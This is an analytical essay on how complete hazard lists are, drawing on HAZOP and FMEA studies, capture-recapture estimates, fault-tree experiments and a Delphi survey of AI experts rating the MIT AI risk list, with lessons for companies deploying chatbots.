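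The later claim doesn't quite match that figure, because Suokas and Pyy counted the factors that contributed to incidents, and one accident scenario can have several. They also judged which factors the methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant, rather than comparing the incidents with lists from real workshops. They already knew what had gone wrong, which could easily make a cause seem more obvious than it would have been beforehand, so real teams may do worse.

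The average also combines very different rates for different types of factor. Suokas and Pyy estimated that the methods would identify 66% of the factors in the physical equipment, 49% of those in human action and 33% of those in management and the flow of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the plant were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management problems mostly in general terms, so some would be listed too broadly to identify the specific fault. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, also name human error and organisational failure as weak points of the method.

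If the Finnish pattern holds for AI, a team that examines only the model is most likely to miss management failures like those in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

### One plant, several methods

Taylor and colleagues took a more direct approach, applying several methods in turn to the Danish distillation unit and recording what each one added. They assumed that together the methods had found every hazard anyone could have identified from the plans, about 200.

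HAZOP had found 35% of the hazards. The team next used action error analysis, going through the operating instructions step by step and considering what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. This raised the total to 99%, and two shorter checks found the rest. HAZOP led to 12 design changes, and action error analysis led to 23.

The 35% figure probably understates how well HAZOP can work. The team carried out the HAZOP before the operating instructions were available, so they had little chance of noticing, for example, that a valve might stay open from the previous step. The unit also worked in batches, and its normal state changed from one step to the next. HAZOP should do better on a plant that runs steadily. The figure also depends on the order of the methods. If the action error analysis had come first, any hazards that both methods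 could find would have been counted under it instead.

The final 100% is true by definition, because the team had no outside list of hazards for comparison. About 20 more hazards, which nobody could have found from the plans, came to light while engineers were preparing the unit for use. With these added to the total, the combined methods had found about 90% of the hazards. Taylor and colleagues published their results immediately afterwards and called them a "half term report", because years of operation might reveal more.

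The most alarming discovery during those last preparations was that a single fault in the control system could open the valve at the bottom of the heated vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. This had come up as a general problem at an earlier meeting, but the notes were ambiguous. The team made some changes that reduced the danger and did not return to it. A simple check of the unit's boundary showed that the hazard was still there. Anyone who had compared the team's list with a list of hazards would have counted this one as found.

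These studies suggest that a single method misses roughly half of the hazards, but the share depends heavily on the method and the kind of hazard, and also on how well a company carries out the analysis. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten companies that operated offshore installations and found that most had modified the standard HAZOP procedure. Some procedures dealt poorly with start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal running. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, claim that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards at these times, though their figure deserves some caution because they work for a consultancy in the field.

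### Reported incidents in hospitals

Shebl and colleagues avoided the main bias of the accident studies. In 2009, two teams at English teaching hospitals used FMEA to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. These incidents came before the workshops, so the workshops could not have prevented them.

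The teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 77%. In seven of the nine incidents they missed, staff had failed to give a dose, and in the other two a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. Omitted doses were the most common type of incident in the hospitals' own database, so the teams could have found this hazard there.

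Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 other members of staff and received three replies. One consultant noticed that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record a patient's weight and age. Three replies are weak evidence of how many hazards the teams missed in total.

At the cancer centre, Gilmore and Rowbottom compared the 36 failures on their team's list with 38 incidents from two years in which the centre treated 750 patients. The team of seven had not foreseen 13 of the incidents (34%). Nine of these were delays or problems with appointments. In the other four, staff twice failed to take an image that a patient needed, once failed to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed, and once encountered a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a similar result from Yang and colleagues, whose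 FMEA of another form of radiotherapy missed 13 of 33 incidents.

In both the antibiotic and lung radiotherapy studies, many of the missed incidents were things staff had failed to do. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team's discussions focused more on mistaken actions than on delays and inaction. They suspect that the scoring contributed, since a delay or a poor explanation rarely has a physical effect that a team can rate for severity. Their remedy is to ask what ensures that each step on the flowchart happens.

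AI risk lists may have the same weakness, because they mostly describe what a system or its user does wrong. The MIT list, for example, has no subdomain for remedies. If Air Canada had asked what ensures that each step happens, it might have planned how to compensate customers whom its chatbot misled.

The missed incidents were mostly minor. None of the 38 at the cancer centre harmed a patient, and the unforeseen incidents in both radiotherapy studies had low average severity scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that completeness can mean either the share of hazards that an analysis finds or the share of the expected loss that those hazards account for. The radiotherapy team probably captured a much larger share of the expected loss than of the hazards, although a severity scale based mainly on physical harm will make delays look trivial.

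Incident reports are also an incomplete standard. Physicists and radiographers reported all 38 of the radiotherapy incidents, and doctors reported none. If doctors' mistakes were less likely to reach the database, the comparison could not show whether the team had foreseen them. A failure that the team foresaw but nobody has reported is also not necessarily a false alarm.

### Two workshops on one clinic

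Having a second team analyse the same system gives a check that doesn't depend on which incidents have already happened or who reported them. *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. Teams that ranked hazards by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that did not. The clearest comparison of two teams' hazard lists, however, comes from healthcare.

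Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Pharmacists ran its community clinics, where patients had a blood test every six to eight weeks so that staff could adjust the dose. Three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer took part in each workshop. Nobody attended both, and none had used prospective hazard analysis before.

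The first workshop lasted two hours and used the structured what-if technique, or SWIFT. At each step of the clinic's work, the facilitators asked questions such as what would happen if staff did not obtain the patient list. The second lasted six hours, including lunch, and used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Both took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same map of the clinic's tasks.

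The what-if group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. When two of the researchers compared the lists, they at first agreed only moderately on which risks matched (a kappa of 0.48), partly because some risks overlapped without being the same. For example, the what-if group listed staff being unaware of a patient's transport needs, while the FMEA group listed a failure to identify any special requirements. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion.

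| | What-if list (61 risks) | FMEA list (72 risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly between the columns because one risk could match two on the other list. Even counting partial matches, more than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other. The overlap varied by task. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and four matched fully. For scheduling appointments, the groups listed 5 and 13 risks, and none matched fully.

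The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all. Those seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. The what-if group chose three risks as its most important. Two of them were on the FMEA list, but the FMEA group had not rated them as high risks.

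Nevertheless, nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards to patients. A team's confidence in its list seems to be weak evidence that the list is complete. Nine of the ten also thought the process needed more time.

The study can't show whether the methods or the people caused the differences, because each method had only one group. The FMEA workshop was also nearly three times as long. But an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues suggests the people matter a lot. Its two groups used FMEA on the same process, and Potts and colleagues report that only a few risks appeared on both lists.

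### Estimating what neither workshop found

If two teams produce such different lists, there are probably many risks that neither team has thought of. Potts and colleagues estimated the number of these risks with capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, then makes a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must contain many more fish than were in the first catch.

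In place of two catches, the researchers had two lists. They used a formula by the statistician D. G. Chapman:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of risks on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. Potts and colleagues counted a partial match as half a match, which makes *m* about 23. With 72 and 61 risks, the formula gives:

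*N* = (73 × 62) ÷ 24 − 1 ≈ 188

They report a total of 190, and the small difference comes from rounding *m*. Together, the two lists contain about 110 different risks (72 + 61 − 23), so about 80 would be on neither.

The FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the other list. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all the risks in the clinic, the total would be about 195. Chapman's version of the calculation adds a minor correction for small samples.

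The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 140 to 235 from chance alone. The way partial matches are counted affects it about as much. Counting them as full matches would give a total of about 150, with some 45 risks on neither list, while not counting them at all would give about 260, with some 140 on neither.

The formula also depends on several assumptions. The table shows how the estimate changes when each one fails.

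| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | Both follow the same prompts or share ideas | Too low |
| | The second team looks for what the first one missed | Too high |
| All hazards are equally easy to find | Both teams find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones | Too low |
| | Each method suits a different kind of hazard | Too high |
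| Both teams study the same set of hazards | The system changes, or one team has a different scope | Too high |
| The matches are correct | Different wording hides a match | Too high |
| | A vague entry matches too many others | Too low |
| Every entry is a real and separate hazard | A list contains false alarms that the other lacks | Too high |

The formula can greatly underestimate the total when some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose a clinic has 100 obvious hazards, which each team has a 60% chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team would list 70 hazards, and 37 would be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 132 hazards instead of 200, and about 30 missed by both teams instead of 97.

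Both groups in the warfarin study used the same task map, and the facilitators had already heard the first group's ideas when they led the second. Some risks must also have been easier to think of than others. These problems probably made the estimate too low. But the two methods may have suited different risks, and the researchers may have overlooked some matches, which would make the estimate too high. Differences in wording are a known problem in such comparisons. When four Nordic companies analysed the safety of one system, they used different terms even for problems they had all identified, according to *Four perspectives on safety analysis*.

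The evidence that both groups missed many risks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 80. Both groups certainly missed at least one important risk. Staff at the clinic took blood samples, but neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, which Potts and colleagues would normally expect a hazard analysis to cover.

Companies sometimes assume that their analyses are far more complete than this. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* supposes, for the sake of argument, that each study finds 95% of hazardous events. Two independent studies would then together miss only 0.25%. But each would also find about 95% of the events on the other's list, compared with about a third in the warfarin clinic. A company can test its assumption cheaply by asking a second team to repeat part of an analysis without seeing the first team's results.

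### Risks outside the map

The estimate of 190 leaves out risks that neither group could have found because they fell outside the task as the researchers defined it. The task map covered only the work that the warfarin service directly controlled, from obtaining a list of patients to the end of the appointment. But patients also saw their family doctors and other services, which had to exchange information with the clinic.

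Potts and colleagues already had other evidence on the service, including investigations of serious incidents, interviews with staff and the minutes of its governance board. The investigations and interviews strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but both workshops missed these risks almost entirely. A third workshop using the same map would probably have missed them too, however carefully its members worked.

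Other risks were missing because they didn't belong to any one task. The governance board had spent a lot of time on the choice and accuracy of the machines that tested patients' blood, and people had also raised the suitability of the rooms, but neither subject got much attention in the workshops. Earlier work had identified patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety issue. The FMEA group raised it but left it off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

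Taylor and colleagues had a similar experience with the distillation unit. They drew a boundary around the equipment to analyse, and later found that many of the overlooked hazards were on that boundary. The action error analysis did better partly because the team followed the consequences of a mistake even when they extended past the boundary. That was how they found that a storage tank outside it needed a valve to prevent a vacuum from forming.

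Potts and colleagues suggest that a team write down the issues outside the scope of its analysis and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. They also recommend checking the scope against other evidence, such as past incidents, before the workshop begins.

Scope has probably shaped AI risk lists in much the same way. For example, La Malfa and colleagues' prompts about single tasks produced few scenarios about job losses. A company that maps its chatbot could leave out the supplier that updates the model, the department that writes the refund policy and the office that handles complaints. Each of these may work properly on its own while the customer still receives an answer that the company won't honour.

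### What it would take to use the method on AI risk lists

The published lists of AI hazards don't meet the requirements for capture-recapture, which would otherwise be a good way to estimate how many hazards are missing from all of them. This is partly because many of the lists draw on the same earlier work. The MIT list and La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy, for example, both derive partly from work by Weidinger and colleagues. Two such lists may share a hazard because both inherited it, but in a capture-recapture estimate the overlap would count as evidence that few hazards were left to find.

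The Reddit taxonomy by Rowe and colleagues is a better candidate because they did not give their language model an existing taxonomy to fill. However, its categories don't correspond to single hazards, so its overlap with the MIT list is 40 entries when counted from the Reddit side and 21 when counted from the MIT side, but the formula needs a single number. In the warfarin study, counting from either side gave almost the same answer.

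A usable study would therefore have to be narrower. An airline, for example, could ask two groups of employees to list the hazards of its customer service chatbot. Both groups would need members from the same departments and a description of the chatbot that included its supplier, the website and the complaints process. They would have to work separately and not ask the same AI model for ideas, because its suggestions would give both lists many of the same entries.

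Each entry would need to describe one specific hazard, with its cause, the resulting event and who would suffer the loss. "Misinformation" would be too broad, but "the chatbot gives an old refund rule after the policy changes" would be specific enough. Two outsiders would agree on what counts as a match before seeing the lists, then compare the entries separately and report how often they agreed. The airline would also need to remove false alarms. A third group would make the estimate more reliable, because with three lists researchers can measure some of the dependence between them.

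The result would apply only to that airline's chatbot, and it would leave out any hazard that none of the groups could have thought of. For example, the supplier might be planning to withdraw the model but not yet have told the airline.

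## What experts overlook when they rate a fixed list of risks

The workshops in chemical plants and hospitals asked people to think of hazards themselves. Researchers who survey AI experts often give them a finished list instead, and ask how likely or how bad each item is. This works well only if the list is nearly complete or the experts notice what it lacks. Experiments with lists of reasons a car won't start, a much simpler subject than AI, suggest that people notice only part of what is missing.

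### A diagram with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams without three of the named branches. The researchers warned every group in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

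A later account by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), gives the average answers.

| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | First shortened diagram (29) | Second shortened diagram (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
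| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full diagram blamed the starting system, the ignition and mischief for 39% of the delays. Students whose diagram omitted those branches should have added that 39% to the 7.8% for other problems, but they attributed only 14.0% to other problems instead of 46.8%. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see, so the shortened diagram made those causes look more important than they were.

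In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This may be the more dangerous error for a company, because a short list of risks could make its AI system seem safer.

The "correct" shares come from other students' guesses, not garage records, so the experiment tests whether people's answers are consistent rather than whether they know about cars. The researchers repeated it with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience and were only somewhat more consistent. The 16 mechanics who saw the first shortened diagram put 21.5% under "all other problems", while the answers of the 13 who saw the full diagram implied 44.1%.

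Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive as lay persons". That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram. With such small groups the difference could be due to chance, but a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing categories.

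Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three of them by varying how believable the diagram's cover story was and by watching people come up with causes on their own:

- *Availability:* people give little weight to causes that don't come to mind.
- *Ambiguity:* people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and may count an ignition fault under "battery".
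- *Credibility:* people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes.

Each explanation would call for a different remedy for AI lists. If the cause is availability, researchers should ask people to name hazards before showing them a list. If the cause is credibility, they should say prominently how they made the list and what they left out, especially when it carries the name of a well-known university. Ambiguity would make the results less worrying, because someone who counts an ignition fault under "battery" hasn't forgotten the fault. The workers who put about half of La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios into one broad MIT category were probably doing something similar.

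### Failures between the parts

Experts have also overlooked hazards in systems they designed themselves, and Slovic and colleagues give several examples. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose.

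An engineer could have listed every part of these systems and still missed the danger, which came from how the parts, or the people around them, affected each other. A company could repeat the Browns Ferry mistake by backing up one chatbot with another that runs on the same supplier's model. The researchers chose these examples after things had gone wrong, so the examples can't show how often experts miss such hazards.

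### How the 2026 Delphi study worked

The largest attempt to have experts rate the MIT list used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without meeting. After each round, the researchers show everyone the group's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and participants can revise their own answers. Anonymity should make people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the feedback should clear up misunderstandings about the questions.

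For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%). Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

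Under business as usual, the average participant gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic measures, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Judged chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
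|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are too close to rank the risks within this group. The count of 18 is also uncertain, because the interval for at least one of these risks, false information, extends below 10%. The researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the threshold.

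The figures also don't show that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the researchers didn't ask about the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

The format may also have raised the estimates. A participant with no idea of the answer might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. In the car experiments, people's estimates depended partly on the categories they were shown, and some of the same effect could be present here.

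Participants in the study also judged which industries and groups were most vulnerable, and these answers are more useful to a deployer. They rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to fraud, security weaknesses and system failures, and healthcare as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. A hospital could reasonably use those ratings to decide which parts of the MIT list to read first.

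### A scale built for catastrophes

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm. The table gives its thresholds for two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
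| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Air Canada's $812.02 bill in the Moffatt case would count as negligible on the study's scale. If its chatbot had misled a thousand customers at the same cost each, the total would still be minor. Most of the deployers' problems described in earlier sections would fall in the bottom three levels, but the study's headline figures cover only the top level.

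Small losses could still add up to a catastrophe if participants summed them, since 100 million customers losing $1,000 each would lose $100 billion. Participants seem to have disagreed about whether to sum them. One, writing about scams, treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, or $100 billion over five years. Another thought even "minor" was too low for overreliance, and pointed out that a single court case with invented citations could cost $10,000. An average is hard to interpret when participants count losses so differently.

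A category's high rating is also weak evidence about the particular hazard that a deployer faces. Experts rated false information, the MIT subdomain closest to the Moffatt case, among the five most severe risks. Its definition covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently, but some of the published comments on it concern scams, trade wars and governments that stay in power through propaganda. An airline that saw the rating might conclude that experts were worried about its chatbot, when at least some of them were thinking of other hazards.

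Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when participants could pick, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture, or the prominence of some risks among people who don't specialise in them. A company that set its budget by the severity ranking would give little to overreliance, although unchecked AI output is one of the more common problems that workers describe.

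### No place for a missing risk

The students in the car experiment at least had a branch for "all other problems". The Delphi study had no such category, and its published procedure doesn't mention asking participants to name risks missing from its list of 24. Participants could explain their ratings in writing, and one used the comments to ask for "another type of AI ecosystem actor", meaning people who never use a system but suffer from its decisions, such as a rejected loan applicant. The study's seven groups already included "affected stakeholders", so the gap may have been in the wording. But since participants apparently weren't asked what was missing, their silence about other gaps is not evidence that the list was complete.

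The researchers wanted confidence that the list represented "the full risk landscape", and they chose the MIT taxonomy partly because its categories were designed to be separate and complete. But the taxonomy is complete only relative to the frameworks it draws on. The researchers also acknowledge that some categories overlap and that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into any of them.

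The Delphi method doesn't require a fixed list. Traditionally, participants name the issues themselves in an open first round, then rate them in later rounds. The researchers had a practical reason for fixing the list, since each risk required about 30 judgements (two severity estimates, vulnerability and responsibility ratings for seven groups, and vulnerability ratings for 14 industries). The average participant claimed expertise in eight risks, and so could face about 240 judgements. One open question at the start would have added little work.

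Even a risk on the list can drop out of the results if the rating scale doesn't cover the harm. The 24 risks included AI welfare, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Several participants said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts. The ten areas also didn't include damage to a company's reputation, so participants could have counted it only as a financial loss.

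### Practitioners on the panel

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says the panel included practitioners from financial services and other large companies. Many participants are also listed as authors of the paper, and the author list includes people from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the General Bank of Canada, the telecoms company MTN and the recruitment company SEEK. The Commonwealth Bank funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting.

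Only a small minority of participants came from ordinary deployers. Of the 227 whose type of employer the paper records, 156 (69%) worked at universities or other research organisations, 9 at frontier AI companies and 30 (13%) at other companies. Some of those 30 probably worked for firms that sell AI governance software or advice, so the number from ordinary deployers may be lower.

Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. These criteria would probably have excluded an airline's complaints manager.

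The paper reports ratings only for the panel as a whole, so it doesn't show whether bankers rated the risks differently from academics. The data are public, but any comparison would be rough because the groups would be small. Only 71 participants claimed expertise in false information, and if 13% of them worked at ordinary companies, the comparison would depend on about nine people.

The written comments give some idea of what practitioners might add. For most risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. One participant with experience at a deployer disagreed about privacy, arguing that the deployer is primarily responsible because it chooses the supplier's contract terms, decides how long to keep chat logs, and trains staff in what they may paste into a chatbot. A company would learn more from this comment than from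 a severity score for "loss of privacy", because the comment identifies settings and rules that somebody can check.

More experts of the same kind would not necessarily add more comments like that one. In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies about hazards, Baruch Fischhoff warns that all the available experts can share the same limits of perspective, and recommends consulting people whose backgrounds differ as much as possible. He also observes that experts tend to exaggerate how central their own subject is. That could have affected the Delphi ratings, because the people who judged each risk's severity were those who claimed to know it best.

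### Weighting experts by past accuracy

The researchers acknowledge that the Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Specialists can be badly overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

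The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first answers some test questions to which the researchers know the answers, giving a range for each. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The researchers turn these scores into weights that add up to 1, and then combine the experts' answers to the real questions:

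*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the first expert's probability, *w*₁ is that expert's weight, and *P* is the combined estimate. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 4% chance that a chatbot will misstate the refund rules next month, and another thinks the chance is 20%. A simple average would be 12%. If the first expert did much better on the test questions and so had a weight of 0.75, the combined estimate would be 8%.

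The weighted estimate should usually be better, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones. That is hard to do for AI catastrophes, because researchers can only write test questions about things that have already happened or that they can measure.

Weights, however good, apply only to the questions in the survey. If no question covers two departments publishing different refund rules, there is no *P* for that hazard. Weighting could even make a list worse if researchers used the same scores to decide whose suggestions to include, because Cooke's method often gives poor scorers a weight of zero. A complaints manager who estimates probabilities badly might be the only person in the company who knows that the chatbot's answers don't match the refund page.

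## Adding incident reports and workers' knowledge to a risk list

A complaints manager who knows about a hazard can add it to a company's risk list only if the company gives staff a way to do so. The radiotherapy department of the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, gave its staff a way by linking its incident-reporting form to its FMEA, a list of possible failures that a team of experts had drawn up in advance. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) counts what the reports added to the list over 15 months.

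### How the radiotherapy list grew

The experts had listed 23 ways standard external radiotherapy could fail. Staff reported problems through a web page for each stage of treatment, such as scanning or planning, without logging in. Each page had a button for every failure listed for that stage, and another for "create a new issue". After pressing a button, the reporter could describe what had happened and had to classify it as an adverse event, a near miss or an inconvenience.

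A safety officer then set aside any report that could not involve an unintended dose of radiation. If someone had reported a listed failure as new, the officer linked the report to the existing entry. If no entry matched, the officer worked backwards from the event to the failures that could have contributed to it, and suggested FMEA scores for them. A team from several professions reviewed these suggestions, and each failure it accepted became a new button on the page.

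Between September 2022 and mid-December 2023, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the FMEA. Ninety-one of the relevant reports matched 11 of the listed failures, and the other 42 led to 16 new entries, so the list grew from 23 failures to 39. The new entry with the highest score was a duplicate patient record, which an administrator might create after mistyping a birthday and failing to find the original. Staff might then not notice that the patient had already had radiotherapy. Another new entry was that a deep-learning model the department used for research could mark healthy tissue as a tumour.

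The original list had covered five of the six adverse events and 17 of the 31 relevant near misses. That is 59% of the total, about the same share as in the antibiotic workshops. The new failures at Erlangen had priority scores similar to those of the original ones, whereas the incidents missed in the lung radiotherapy study were mostly minor. This may be because the officer at Erlangen had left out reports with negligible effects.

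The reports did much less to revise the experts' priorities. Kornek and colleagues compared the number of reports of each failure with the rate the experts had expected, using a sequential test, which lets researchers check the evidence as it arrives. For a failure that occurs at random, the test keeps a running score:

*L* = *n* ln(*r*₁ ÷ *r*₀) − (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*t*

Here *n* is the number of reports after *t* years, *r*₀ is the yearly rate the experts expected, and *r*₁ is the next rate on the scale. With the error rates the team chose (10% in each direction), the rating goes up when *L* reaches about 2.2. Suppose the experts expected four cases a year and the next rate on the scale is 12. Six reports in six months would give an *L* of 2.6, enough to raise the rating, but five would give only 1.5.

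Only one of the 23 ratings changed. It covered healthy organs that were labelled wrongly, outlined wrongly or left off the scan, which staff reported 68 times in 15 months. The experts had expected these errors several times a year, but after ten months the test supported a rate of at least once a month. The failure's risk priority number rose by a third, and the department changed its procedures, templates and training. But the reports averaged more than four a month, so even the new rating looks low.

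The team never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports might only mean that staff weren't filing them. Twelve of the original failures drew no reports. Eight were probably just rare, but for the other four nobody could tell whether the precautions were working or staff weren't reporting problems. This cautious rule means that reports can only add to the department's concerns and never free up money for something else. Kornek and colleagues suggest having software also count successes, such as how often staff finish their outlines on time, which could justify lowering a rating.

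The study doesn't show that patients became safer, because Kornek and colleagues did not compare injuries before and after the change, or with injuries in another department. A second workshop might also have found some of the 16 new failures without any incident reports, but they didn't hold one. Two of the researchers have a patent pending on parts of the software.

Staff also saved time by skipping the buttons when the page showed too many, and pressing "new issue" instead. The department received 0.6 reports per 1,000 treatment sessions, while two cancer centres in another study had 1.3 per 1,000, so staff probably left many problems unreported. The safety officer passed most software and hardware faults, along with complaints about time pressure, to management meetings because they affected staff more than patients. A company that did the same would keep outages off its AI risk list,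 although Microsoft's records suggest outages are among the most common failures.

### Two attempts to combine sources for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace. The method estimates how likely each chain of events is to end in harm and how bad the harm would be. Assessors look for these chains from the top down, using a taxonomy that covers an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access that let it act, and the areas of life it could damage.

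The taxonomy's upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but its specific hazards are only examples. Assessors must add others that suit the system, so they supply most of the detail that a deployer could act on. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest consulting hazard lists from fields such as cybersecurity, industry-specific catalogues, and collections of AI risks and incidents, including the MIT list. They also recommend asking experts and stakeholders, and using language models under human supervision.

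When assessors disagree about a risk, they compare their assumptions and revise their estimates, in a process based on the Delphi method. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a catastrophe, but it pushes scores up as the team grows. If each assessor had an independent 10% chance of rating a hazard too high, a team of five would overrate it 41% of the time. Inflated scores would make it harder for a deployer to choose between hazards.

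Wisakanto and colleagues did not test whether assessors find more hazards with the method than without it. When their paper appeared, the workbook that guides assessors was an early version in its first user tests, though specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed it and liked much of it. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that preset categories can stop assessors from thinking of unusual risks. The six categories they supply for summarising results, such as "governance breakdown", all concern society as a whole, so a deployer would have to write its own categories for lost work or legal costs.

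In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) drew an initial set of categories from five expert guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. Kong then searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for risks that the guides did not cover, and found 90 relevant incidents. Most fitted the existing categories. The finished taxonomy has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

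Kong attributes the good fit to how extreme reported incidents are, but the categories are also so broad that almost any incident would fit them. The paper doesn't count the incidents that fitted badly or describe a rule for settling conflicts between a guide and an incident. Because the guides came first, the incidents could only fill gaps in a structure that experts had already chosen. Sorting the incidents before reading the guides would have been a fairer test of whether the two sources differ.

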